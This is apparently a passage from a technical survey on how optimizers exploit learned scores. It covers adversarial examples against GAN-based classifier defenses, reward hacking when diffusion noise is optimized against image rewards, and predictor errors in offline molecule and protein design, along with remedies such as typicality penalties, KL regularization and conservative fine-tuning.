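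Hallucination-aware sampling aims to prevent errors instead of detecting them. Jin and colleagues argue that false content enters when the diffusion model proposes its next step, before the correction towards the measurements, so their method changes only that proposal. The 91.9% preference for their method excluded ties, where no method was preferred by most readers. Ties were the great majority of cases. The full counts below cover 1,000 faces per row.

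| Task | Readers saw the true image | New method preferred | Original preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a large square | No | 68 | 6 | 926 |
| Filling a large square | Yes | 102 | 10 | 888 |
| Removing Gaussian blur | No | 7 | 6 | 987 |
| Removing Gaussian blur | Yes | 25 | 4 | 971 |
| Removing motion blur | No | 2 | 4 | 994 |
| Removing motion blur | Yes | 23 | 5 | 972 |

For the two blur tasks together, readers without the true image preferred the new method 9 times and the original 10 times. With the true image, the count was 48 to 9. The methods differed in accuracy, but readers largely could not see this from the outputs alone. The original method also scored better on an automatic measure of realism on all three tasks, although the new one was closer to the true images pixel by pixel. On a more varied set of photographs with Gaussian blur, readers who saw the true image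 preferred the new method 8 times and the original 3 times, with 989 ties. These are too few preferences to show a difference.

Jin and colleagues state that their method does not detect hallucinations, and it also does not correct a wrong prior. When the prior is wrong, more information about the doubtful detail is a better safeguard. In the two patients with false marks in the temporal lobes, additional scans settled whether the marks were real. For similar reasons, some staff at the institution that produced *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* prefer to combine accelerated and conventional scans in the same examination, although this gives up some of the time saved.

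## High-scoring failures inside the range

In image reconstruction, the true image always scores well. But a learned score can rank a bad output far above a good one, even when a generator could easily produce both. Restricting the search to the generator's range removes only the exploits outside it.

Researchers have tested this on image classifiers, where people can check every answer, and on image generators that search for pictures that a reward model scores highly.

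### Classifiers and the off-manifold hypothesis

Someone who knows an image classifier's parameters can often change a picture so slightly that it looks the same to a person but the classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers call such a picture an *adversarial example*. Here the proxy is the classifier's output, and the true objective is the label a person would give.

One explanation of adversarial examples is that they lie far from the manifold of real data. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) set out the reasoning in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. Suppose the real images of each class lie on their own manifold, these manifolds don't touch, and the classifier labels every point on them correctly. Any misclassified image must then lie off the manifolds, and moving it to the nearest point on them should correct the label.

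In 2018, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa used this idea to build a defense called Defense-GAN. Before classifying a picture x, it searches for the latent vector z that minimizes ‖G(z) − x‖ and gives the classifier G(z) instead of x. This is the latent search of Bora and colleagues with every pixel measured. As in the linear example, this projection removes most random noise but leaves any change along the surface, and an adversary can choose such a change. The defense also relies on the classifier making no mistakes on the surface.

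### What tests of the defense found

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that was 99.3% accurate. They searched for pictures that the generator could produce exactly and that closely resembled a test digit but received a different label. The search succeeded every time. On average, these pictures needed 1.46 times as much distortion as adversarial examples for the undefended classifier. Restricting the search to the generator's range made the errors somewhat harder to reach but did not remove them. A perfect projection onto that range would have returned each of these pictures unchanged.

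Defense-GAN did better against the examples inside the range than a perfect projection would have. Its search rarely found the exact nearest output, so the classifier usually received a slightly different picture and often labeled it correctly. This protection came from the inaccuracy of the search, not from the range itself. In a different kind of test, Athalye and colleagues reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%.

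Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later overcame that protection in *The Robust Manifold Defense* by finding pictures inside the range that the classifier still got wrong after Defense-GAN's inexact search. Accuracy on the 10,000 test digits fell to 3% with the same limit on distortion. It fell to 5% with the search settings that Defense-GAN's designers had recommended.

A softer restriction also failed. PixelDefend replaces a picture with a nearby one that is more probable under a generative model. The classifier was 95% accurate on unaltered small color photographs. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%.

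Later defenses use diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to the input image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The added noise should drown out a small adversarial change. This makes many attacks harder, but stronger tests have repeatedly found less robustness than earlier evaluations reported, so it is best regarded as a partial defense. Research on it was still active in 2025 and 2026.

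### Errors on realistic images

A classifier that is 99.3% accurate gets about 70 of 10,000 unaltered test digits wrong, and a search can look for other realistic images that the classifier gets wrong. Stutz, Hein and Schiele argued in 2019 that adversarial examples on the manifold are essentially generalization errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on new data from the same population. On their account, a classifier that generalizes better should also make fewer of these errors, but robustness to changes that leave the manifold is a separate matter.

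If these are ordinary mistakes, more training should help. Jalal and colleagues searched for pairs of latent vectors whose images looked nearly the same but received different labels. They trained the classifier to treat both images alike, alternating this with standard adversarial training on altered images. The table shows the resulting accuracy when an adversary may change an image of a digit by a vector of limited length.

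| Training method | Changes up to 1.5 | Changes up to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES, the previous best at 1.5 | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| With pairs from the generator's range | 96.26% | 95.21% |

The generator was more useful here for finding the classifier's errors than for hiding them. However, these accuracies come from a standard attack, and a stronger one could lower them. With too many generated pairs, the classifier also overfit to the generator's artifacts.

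Wrong answers are harder to identify for faces than for digits. Jalal and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical faces, and a classifier that labeled faces as male or female gave the two faces different labels in 57% of the pairs. After training, this fell to 22%. The two faces often differed slightly in a relevant feature, such as facial hair, so a changed label was not always a clear mistake.

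### Bad outputs that a continuous generator must contain

A generator can also introduce bad outputs that are absent from the data. Suppose the data consist of only two values, −1 and 1, and a generator turns one normal random number z into an output. If the generator is continuous and can produce both values, it must also produce 0 somewhere, by the intermediate value theorem. It can make the values in between rare by rising from −1 to 1 over a narrow range of z. If that range is −0.005 to 0.005, only about 4 random draws in 1,000 fall within it. But if the score is highest at 0, an optimizer will choose 0 every time.

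Jang and colleagues proved a general version for latent vectors drawn from a mixture of normal distributions. If the real data form more separate pieces than the mixture has components, and the noise in the data meets certain conditions, any continuous generator gives substantial probability density to some point where the real data have little.

Keeping the latent vector typical does not prevent this. Nearly all random latent vectors lie on a connected shell, so a path from a vector for a 3 to a vector for an 8 can stay on the shell. If realistic 3s and realistic 8s form separate pieces, some output along that path belongs to neither.

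Jang and colleagues also measured the effect on projection, using two-dimensional patterns such as interlocking crescents and spirals. They displaced points by 0.2 from the pattern, then tried to return them by searching the generator's latent space. With an ordinary generator, the results were on average 0.65 to 1.52 from the correct points, so projection left the points farther away than the displacement had. A generator with a separate latent cluster for each class reduced these errors to between 0.15 and 0.44. Part of the improvement came from starting the search once in each cluster, because some failures came from a bad starting point rather than the generator's shape.

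### Searching a diffusion model's noise

An image generator with a reward model gives the optimizer much more freedom than a digit classifier does. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) search for high-scoring pictures without changing the diffusion model's parameters. Their sampler starts from random noise and adds fresh noise at each of 50 denoising steps. They treat all of this noise as one latent vector and, separately for each picture, adjust it in small steps to raise the reward.

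The optimizer controls about 50 times as many numbers as the model's output contains, so counting dimensions gives no reason to expect the range to exclude any pictures. Tang and colleagues prove that small enough steps never lower the average reward, but their theorem does not cover picture quality.

One small test used a diffusion model trained to produce points on a ring with a radius between 0.8 and 1.2. The reward was highest at (1.4, 1.4), well outside the ring. After 1,000 steps, every optimized sample had left the ring. These samples were still in the model's range because the model had produced them, but random noise would almost never have led to them.

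The same thing happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. Tang and colleagues asked for a black duck and rewarded brightness, the average value of all the pixels. By about step 20 the duck looked blue, and by step 50 it was white.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the reward has a shortcut, and the optimized pictures remain barely distinguishable from the model's ordinary output. In the second, the optimized pictures are ones the model would not normally produce. The paper's proposed remedy addresses only the second kind.

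### Why the length of the noise is not enough

A noise vector of 16,384 numbers has a typical length of √16,384 = 128, and nearly every random draw comes within 3 of that. Adding 0.1 to every number raises the length only to about 128.6, well within the normal variation, but moves the average value about 13 of its own standard deviations from zero. A search that held the length fixed, as Jia and colleagues did for reconstruction, would not prevent a shift like this.

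A noise vector with repeated numbers can also pass a check on length. Tang and colleagues drew a quarter of the numbers at random and repeated that block four times. The block of 4,096 numbers has a length of about 64, and four copies double that to about 128, which is ordinary for 16,384 random numbers, but the picture was poor. The penalty λ‖z‖² would pull the noise towards a vector of zeros, which produced a picture with nothing recognizable in it.

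Tang and colleagues therefore test other properties of the noise. They divide the vector into m pairs of numbers and compute two quantities:

- M₁ is the length of the average pair, which should be close to zero.
- M₂ measures how far the numbers in the pairs depart from having variance one and being uncorrelated.

Standard inequalities limit how often random noise would produce values this large. For M₁ the limit is

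p₁ = 2 exp(−mM₁²/4),

capped at one, and a similar formula gives p₂ for M₂. In the example with 0.1 added to every number, m is 8,192 and M₁ is about 0.14, so p₁ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The search then maximizes

reward + γ · average of (log p₁ + log p₂),

where γ is the weight of the penalty. The average is over random reorderings of the noise, because a shuffled normal vector is exactly as probable as the original.

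Because the penalty is averaged over all orderings of the vector, it depends only on the vector's values, not their order. Sorting a random vector would leave the penalty unchanged, although a random draw would essentially never come out sorted. A low penalty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a vector to be typical noise.

Still, the penalty helped in the tests. Tang and colleagues rewarded brightness for prompts asking for black animals, and darkness for prompts asking for white ones. With the penalty, the reward rose somewhat more slowly, but the pictures matched their prompts much better throughout. The effect was smaller for Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore, three rewards computed by networks trained on human ratings or preferences. When the target was the Aesthetic Score, the penalty kept the other two scores from falling.

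With the penalty, the longest runs raised the average Aesthetic Score from 5.37 to 8.59. Generating random pictures for ten minutes and keeping the best gave 6.53. These are all model scores, so they don't show whether people would prefer the pictures.

### Controlling the picture instead of the noise

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) report that noise optimization still exploits rewards even with the probability penalty. In one example, they asked for a picture of a fly and optimized the Aesthetic Score, and the result scored highly but did not show a fly. When they rewarded darkness, pictures of a white cat became almost completely black.

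They argue that closeness in noise does not imply closeness in images. Their proof uses a simple process in which each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds normal noise with variance σ². After many steps from two different starting values z₁ and z₂, the KL divergence between the two distributions of results is approximately

(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)² / 2σ².

With σ = 1 and starting values 0.1 apart, this is about 0.5 nats for θ = 10 and 50 nats for θ = 100. So no single limit on the difference in noise works for every network. The proof does not show how sensitive any particular trained model is, but Zhai and colleagues also present pictures that changed markedly after tiny changes to the noise.

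The objection also doesn't quite fit the penalty, which punishes improbable noise rather than distance from the starting noise. Two independent random draws are far apart, yet both are typical. The penalty has a more basic limit, which is that typical noise can still produce a bad picture. Suppose one typical draw in a million produces an attractive picture that ignores the prompt. Someone generating pictures at random will probably never see it, but an optimizer can find it without making the noise look unusual.

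MIRA instead penalizes the KL divergence between the pictures that the model would produce from the optimized noise and from the original noise. Nobody can compute this exactly for a real image model, so Zhai and colleagues use an approximation based on the network's outputs at each denoising step. They leave open how accurate it is. A true KL divergence is never negative, but their approximation can be, because it is a difference between two sums. In principle, an optimizer could exploit that too, by pushing the difference further below zero.

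MIRA's pictures stayed much closer to the base model's ordinary output than Direct Noise Optimization's did, scoring 0.063 against 0.281 on CMMD, a distance between two collections of images. A low CMMD doesn't show that the pictures are good, since an optimizer that did nothing would also score very low. The table gives results for 45 animal prompts with the Aesthetic Score as the reward. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, served as the judge.

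| Method | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | Judge preferred it to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Noise Optimization | 9.044 | 22.959 | 42.2% |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 25.964 | 60.0% |
| Best of 50 random pictures | 6.111 | 24.070 | 55.6% |

The base model's Aesthetic Score was 5.367, so MIRA's gain was less than a tenth of Direct Noise Optimization's. Picking the best of 50 random pictures gave a higher score than MIRA in a third of the time, and its noise was typical by construction. The judge preferred MIRA to the base model for 27 of the 45 prompts and best-of-50 to the base model for 25, too small a difference to show which method is better. MIRA had a much clearer advantage over best-of-50 when the reward was brightness or darkness. The judge's instructions also discouraged vivid colors and unnatural lighting, which would count against an aggressive optimizer.

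Human preferences give better evidence. In a study with 100 volunteers, Zhai and colleagues found that people preferred MIRA to Direct Noise Optimization in 80.30% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ties counted as half. On SDXL, a larger model, with HPSv2 as the reward, the figure was only 55.75%. The benefit of staying close to the original picture probably depends on how misleading the reward is and how far the optimizer can raise it.

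### Equally probable outputs

Even when computed exactly, a penalty based on the model's own probabilities doesn't favor either of two pictures if the base model gives them the same probability. Only the proxy score then determines which becomes more common, as He and colleagues point out. If the worse picture scores one point higher and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1, the worse picture becomes about 22,000 times as common as the better one.

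GARDO fine-tunes the image model instead of searching its noise. Within each batch, it compares each picture's rank under the proxy with its average rank under two other learned rewards. It applies the KL penalty only to the pictures that the proxy ranks unusually high by comparison, about 10% of the total. It also updates the reference model during training and favors high-scoring pictures that differ from the rest.

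He and colleagues tested it with two hand-written rewards, one for legible text and one for showing the requested objects. They measured general quality with HPSv3, a learned preference score they did not use in training.

| Training | Text reward | HPSv3 after text training | Object reward | HPSv3 after object training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
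| KL penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO achieved nearly as much reward as training without a penalty, with much less damage to quality. On the object task, however, its HPSv3 score was lower than the base model's, and the ordinary penalty gave a higher quality score but a smaller reward. The selection also fails if the other reward models share the proxy's mistake, because GARDO doesn't penalize a flaw that all three models score highly.

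### Sharp rewards

Another possible warning sign is how abruptly the reward changes around a picture. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking with adversarial examples, since in both cases a small change to an image can greatly raise a score without a visible reason. They define the sharpness of a reward r as the average of

r(x) − min r(x + ε),

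where the minimum is over all changes ε shorter than a small fixed length. A large value means that a slight change to the picture can remove much of its reward.

One study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked sharpness during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, two learned scores used as stand-ins for human preference. The measurements come from successive stages of training, so sharpness and the scores may each have changed as training went on, and the correlations alone do not show that sharpness lowered the scores.

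Kim and Sim provide stronger evidence through an intervention. They changed training to maximize approximately the lowest reward near each picture, and they applied the same idea to small changes in the model's parameters. Adding this to AlignProp, an existing method, raised HPSv2.1, a version of the training reward, from 24.93 to 32.02 on one set of prompts. PickScore rose from 20.21 to 21.53 and ImageReward from 0.032 to 0.528. Their separate human study had only 17 raters, and they treat it as supporting evidence.

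Smoothing cannot correct every reward. Brightness, for example, is the average of the pixels, so a small change of a given length can lower it by the same amount in any picture, except where pixels are already at their limit. The black duck and the white duck have the same sharpness, so the smoothed reward would still favor the white one.

### Range, typicality and correct scores

An output can be in the range, come from typical noise and still have the wrong score. The points outside the ring were in the range but came from atypical noise, and their reward was correct because it was the formula the experimenters had chosen. The digits that Athalye and colleagues found were also in the range, but the classifier labeled them incorrectly. The best of 50 random pictures is in the range and comes from typical noise, and its high score may reflect a real improvement or an error in the reward.

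A designer can check the first two properties without knowing the true objective. Latent search can test whether the generator can produce an output, at least approximately, and statistical tests can detect many kinds of atypical noise. Neither method shows whether the score is right. Checking that requires evidence from outside the score, such as a person's label for a digit or a laboratory measurement of a new design scored by a learned predictor.

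## Design problems scored by a learned predictor

Measuring how strongly a new molecule binds to a protein takes time and money. Designers of molecules, proteins and materials therefore often fit a predictor to the results of past experiments, search for designs with high predicted scores, and test only the final candidates. Researchers call this *offline model-based optimization*. "Offline" means that the search runs no new experiments, so nothing corrects it when the predictor is wrong.

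The proxy here is the predicted score, and the true objective is the property the laboratory would measure. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a review, notes that a flawed score does limited harm when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules. The risk is larger when a generator optimizes the score.

### How a search finds the predictor's errors

In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict a molecule's penalized logP, a score that is higher for molecules that repel water, are easy to make and contain few rings. Only 2.7% of the molecules in their data had two or more carbon rings. The network's root mean squared error was 25.5 on those molecules and 4.6 on all the molecules, so this group accounts for about five-sixths of the total squared error.

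A search for the highest prediction favors such a group. Suppose there are 1,000 molecules and the errors are normal with mean zero. The largest overestimate would be about 51 points among the 27 molecules with two or more rings and about 6 points among the other 973. The top prediction will therefore usually belong to one of those 27, even if its true score is poor.

The unrestricted search proposed a molecule with rings. Yao and colleagues report that its true score was −11.4, while the best molecule in the data scored 11.3. They suggest that the shortage of examples with rings caused the error.

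### Control scores

A second predictor can expose some of these errors without any new experiments. Renz and colleagues, in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, applied this idea to programs that generate molecules. Langevin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, later repeated the test, which works as follows:

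1. Split the tested molecules into two sets.
2. Train the predictor that will guide the search on one set.
3. Train a control predictor on the same set, and another control on the other set.
4. During the search, record all three scores. Each is a predicted probability that the molecule is active against the target.

The guiding score rose during the search, but the control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the particular predictor that guided it. Langevin and colleagues reproduced the gap on three protein targets, with three generators and ten runs of each.

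Langevin and colleagues then checked whether the predictors disagreed before any search. They set aside a tenth of the molecules, trained the three predictors on the rest, and compared their scores on the held-out tenth. The predictors already disagreed about the high-scoring molecules, so the researchers blame the predictive models and not the generators.

The reply makes the problem harder for a designer to fix. The held-out molecules came from the same population as the training data, so a search restricted perfectly to that population would still encounter the disagreement. Comparing generated molecules with real ones that have the same guiding score would show how much the search adds. Control scores also can't reveal any error that both sets share, such as a faulty laboratory test.

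### Three sources of shortfall

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, worked out which errors a restriction can remove. In their model, each design is a list of D numbers, but all real designs lie on a flat d-dimensional subspace. A few designs have measured scores, but most do not. The method fits a predictor to the measured designs, uses it to label the rest, and trains a diffusion model to generate designs with any requested score a.

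Every design x has a part x∥ inside the subspace and a part x⊥ perpendicular to it. In the version that Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) give in *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, the true score is

f(x) = g(x∥) + h(x⊥),

where h is zero on the subspace and zero or negative elsewhere. A protein that departs from the structure natural proteins share, for example, may be unstable and lose its function.

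The shortfall is the requested score minus the average true score of the generated designs. It has three parts:

- *Reward-estimation error* is the requested score minus the true average of the real-looking designs that the predictor scores at a.
- *On-support error* is the score lost inside the subspace because the diffusion model generates the wrong mix of those designs.
- *Off-support error* is the average penalty for leaving the subspace.

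Suppose a user requests a score of 10. Designs predicted to score 10 truly average 7, which is 3 points short. The model's own designs average 6 if we count only the part inside the subspace, which loses 1 more point. Leaving the subspace lowers the average by another 2 points, to 4. Keeping every design exactly on the subspace would remove this off-support error of 2, but the designs would still average 4 points below the request.

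Knowing the subspace also makes the predictor easier to learn. The bound on the reward-estimation error contains the factor √(d log n / n), where n is the number of measured designs. This factor depends on d rather than D, so with D = 64 and d = 16 it is half what it would be without the subspace. But another factor in the bound grows when the user requests a higher score a, because the requested designs move further from the measured ones. The on-support error also grows with a. In one special case, its bound is proportional to a until a reaches about d, and to a² beyond that.

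In a simulation with these dimensions, the true average at first rose almost in line with the requested value, then fell at higher values because the designs drifted away from both the training data and the subspace. The diffusion model therefore restricted the designs only approximately. Yuan and colleagues also guided Stable Diffusion with a learned predictor, using an artificial scoring network as the truth so that they could measure the error. Requesting higher values raised the predicted score but widened the gap between the predicted and true scores.

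### Keeping gradient guidance on the subspace

A common way to steer a diffusion model is to add the gradient of the reward, the direction in which it rises fastest, at every denoising step. Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, show why this can damage the designs. If the reward rises only in a direction g perpendicular to the subspace, denoising pulls the design towards the subspace while the guidance pushes it away. They prove that the average result is displaced by Cg, where C is more than about 0.08 times the minimum guidance strength.

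Their corrected guidance looks ahead to the finished design. At each step the model has a noisy design x_t and can predict the clean design x̂₀ that it will lead to. The guidance adjusts x_t to reduce

(y − gᵀx̂₀)²,

where y is a target score. By the chain rule, the adjustment is a multiple of Jᵀg, where J is the Jacobian of x̂₀ with respect to x_t. An exact denoiser always predicts a design on the subspace, and its prediction depends only on the part of x_t inside the subspace. Multiplying by Jᵀ therefore turns any g into a direction within the subspace. This is the same kind of filter that keeps latent search within a generator's range. When g is perpendicular to the subspace, Jᵀg is zero and the guidance does nothing, which is correct because no design on the subspace scores better than another.

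The proof covers any distribution of data on a flat subspace. A trained network only approximates the exact denoiser, but in simulations the corrected guidance still left a much smaller off-subspace component than the raw gradient did. However, if the predictor's gradient points in a wrong direction within the subspace, the corrected guidance keeps that error. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the gradient comes from the true objective.

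Their results also put a price on the restriction. For a concave objective and a simplified denoiser, the average design converges to the point on the subspace that maximizes

f(x) − (λ/2)‖x − μ‖²,

where μ is the average of the training data and the distance counts for more in directions where the data varied little. The proof needs λ to exceed a number that depends on the curvature of f. Suppose f(x) = −½(x − 10)² and the data have mean 0 and variance 1. Then λ must exceed 1, and the guaranteed result is 10/(1 + λ), less than 5, although the best design is 10.

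Retraining the model on its own guided designs removes this pull. Guo and colleagues prove that the average then converges to the best point on the subspace. But in their simulation, retraining also increased the errors off the subspace.

### Searching a latent space of molecules

*Automatic chemical design using a data-driven continuous representation of molecules* (Gómez-Bombarelli et al., 2016) searches for molecules with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network turns a molecule into a latent vector, and its decoder network turns a latent vector into a text string describing a molecule. A search can move smoothly between latent vectors, which is impossible with strings. An ordinary autoencoder may have large "dead areas" that decode to strings describing no possible molecule. The variational version adds noise and a penalty during training to encourage every area to decode to strings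 that describe possible molecules.

The search still reached dead regions. It used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks the next point by how much it might improve on the best one. In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017) decoded latent points at increasing distances from the training data, each one 500 times. The share of valid molecules fell with distance and was lowest for the points Bayesian optimization had chosen. Far from the data, the decoder often returned methane, which is written as the single letter C.

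The constrained search multiplied the expected improvement at each latent point by a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that the point would decode successfully. Over 80% of the points it chose gave usable molecules (valid, with text at least about five characters long), compared with under 5% without the constraint. The gain in distinct new molecules was much smaller, partly because the constrained search could return the same molecule repeatedly.

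The quality of the new molecules also improved. The table shows the percentile at which their average score would rank among the training molecules. QED is a standard estimate of how drug-like a molecule is, and the composite scores subtract penalties for rings and for being hard to make.

| Score | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Composite logP | 36 | 92 |
| Composite QED | 14 | 72 |
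| QED | 11 | 79 |

These scores come from fixed formulas, so the gain reflects better decoding rather than protection from a predictor's mistakes. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato add that maximizing logP is the wrong goal in chemistry, because a drug needs a value within a certain range. They also ran a search with a learned predictor of solar-cell efficiency, and the new molecules averaged above the 90th percentile. But they used the same kind of learned score to guide the search and to evaluate the molecules, so the result doesn't show how efficient the molecules would really be.

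The decoder's uncertainty can serve as the warning instead. Notin and colleagues tried two versions of this in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (2021). One lets the search move freely until the uncertainty passes a threshold, and the other builds the uncertainty into the model that guides the search. Both aim to avoid invalid designs, and in several tests the search also reached substantially higher scores. Even when the decoder's uncertainty is low, the predictor can still overrate a valid molecule.

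In *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2020), Tripp and colleagues change the restriction during the search. They periodically retrain the autoencoder with more weight on high-scoring designs, so that more of the latent space decodes to designs like them. In a test on simple two-dimensional shapes, where the goal was a large area, retraining brought shapes with very large areas into the latent space. This works when each round adds real measurements. If the scores came only from a fixed predictor, retraining could fill the latent space with the designs that the predictor overrates most.

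### Staying near the tested designs

Yao and colleagues restrict the search to designs that resemble the tested ones. They train a second network, the *critic*, to give high values to tested designs and low values to the search's proposals. A proposal z is acceptable if its critic value c(z) is at least the average over the tested designs. The search therefore maximizes

predicted score − λ · (average c over tested designs − c(z)).

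They recalculate the weight λ during the search and retrain the critic every four rounds so that the critic adapts to the new designs. No single value of λ set by hand worked best on all eight of their design tasks.

The benefit depends heavily on how many final designs the laboratory can test. Each score below is that of the best design tested, averaged over ten runs, and both searches use Bayesian optimization.

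| Task | Best in data | Plain, 1 test | Critic, 1 test | Plain, 128 tests | Critic, 128 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized logP | 11.3 | −52.5 | 21.3 | 135.3 | 122.1 |
| Protein fluorescence | 3.53 | 1.43 | 3.60 | 2.26 | 3.74 |
| Gene expression | 7.12 | 5.65 | 7.51 | 8.26 | 8.36 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.586 | 0.570 | 0.942 | 0.954 |
| Robot shape | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

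With one test, adding the critic moved three results from worse than the existing data to better than it, though the logP result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33.2. With 128 tests, the two searches performed similarly on gene expression and DNA binding, and the plain search did better on logP. An overrated design wastes only one of the 128 tests, so the plain search can try riskier candidates.

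Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, separate two jobs that the critic combines. They start from a diffusion model trained on a large collection of valid designs, such as natural DNA sequences, and a smaller set with measured scores. A KL penalty discourages invalid designs. But a sequence can be perfectly natural and still unlike anything in the measured set, and there the predictor may be badly wrong. They therefore subtract an uncertainty term u(x) from the predicted score r̂(x) and aim for the distribution

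q(x) ∝ base(x) · exp((r̂(x) − u(x)) / β).

Suppose two sequences are equally probable under the base model. The first has a predicted score of 9 with an uncertainty of 4, and the second has a predicted score of 7 with an uncertainty of 1. With only a KL penalty, the optimized model generates the first sequence more often. Subtracting the uncertainty from each score gives 5 and 6, so the model then generates the second more often.

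Their guarantee assumes that the predictor's error at every valid design is at most u(x). The reduced score r̂(x) − u(x) then never exceeds the true score r(x) and never falls more than 2u(x) below it. After each model's KL penalty is subtracted, the tuned model's average true score is therefore at least any rival's minus twice the rival's average uncertainty. The guarantee is weaker against rivals whose designs are less like the measured ones.

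In practice, nobody can check the assumption for every design. One version of the method trains several predictors on resampled data and uses the lowest prediction, which fails if they all make the same mistake. Still, both versions outperformed fine-tuning without the uncertainty term on DNA sequences of 200 letters and RNA sequences of 50. The researchers withheld the best sequences from the training data. They took the "true" score from a separate network trained on other measurements, and they queried that network a few times to choose settings.

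### What past experiments can reveal

A predictor can be accurate on nearly every design and still be useless for finding the best one. If one combination in a million opens a safe, a predictor that always answers "closed" is almost never wrong. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs by Balkanski and colleagues that the problem extends to functions that are easy to optimize when one can test any design. For one class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, a program can learn to predict values accurately from a reasonable number of samples. Yet no method that uses only such samples can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, because the samples don't reveal the structure that determines the best design.

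Qian and colleagues propose the more useful requirement that the predictor be accurate at every design the search evaluates. They prove, for instance, that a greedy search then keeps much of its usual guarantee. A greedy search builds a set by repeatedly adding the item that helps most, and the guarantee applies to problems where each addition helps less as the set grows. With exact scores, a greedy set of ten items is worth at least 65% of the best possible set. By their formula, this lower bound falls to 59% if the predictions along the search path are within 1% of the truth, and to 30% if they are within 10%.

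This suggests that any restriction on the search helps if it keeps the search path where the predictor is accurate. A realistic-looking path may still pass through regions where the predictor is inaccurate.

In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that the search doesn't need accurate scores if the predictor ranks designs correctly. A predictor that overrates every design by 100 points has a large squared error but ranks them perfectly. They train their predictor to rank good designs above bad ones, and they bound the probability that it ranks a nearly optimal design below a worse one. The bound grows with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the data. In a test on a two-dimensional function, with the predictor trained on the worst 60% of the available points, ranking errors did become more common farther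 from the data.

### Designs better than any in the data

Most design work is meant to improve on what already exists. If the restriction admits only designs that closely resemble the tested ones, it may exclude every real improvement, so the added safety comes with representation error.

On standard benchmarks, however, methods do find better designs. In *Learning Design-Score Manifold to Guide Diffusion Models for Offline Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model on designs and their scores together, so each denoising step adjusts both. Without guidance, the model's designs scored within the range of the training data. Guiding it towards better scores produced designs that scored beyond that range, which would have been ruled out by staying close to the model's ordinary output.

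The table gives the best of 128 tested designs, on a scale where 1 is the best design in a larger hidden data set.

| Task | Best in data | Plain gradient ascent | Lyu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.941 | 0.968 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.959 | 0.969 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.543 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.988 | 0.985 |
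| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.686 | 0.679 |

Plain gradient ascent on a predictor did worse than the existing data on both robots, but came within 0.04 of the newer methods on the other three tasks. For the short DNA sequences, this may be because there are only 65,536 possible strings of eight DNA letters, and all of them are valid designs.

Zhou and colleagues also removed the best superconductors from the training data, with cuts ranging from the top 10% to the top 70%. With 128 tests, their method scored over 0.1 higher than a diffusion model that generates designs from a fixed target score. With one test and most of the good examples removed, the two scored about the same. Multiple tests are especially valuable when the search has to go well beyond the data.

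Going beyond the data is reasonable when the predictor has the right structure. Uehara and colleagues show that their guarantee can cover designs unlike any measured one, as long as the measurements cover the features the predictor uses. Suppose a protein scores 1 unmodified, 3 with mutation A, and 2 with mutation B. If the effects add, the protein with both mutations scores 4, higher than any measured protein. But if the two mutations together stop the protein from folding, it may score 0. The three measurements are the same in both cases, so deciding whether to allow the double mutant requires other knowledge of how the mutations interact, or a new experiment.

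## Keeping a language model close to its base model

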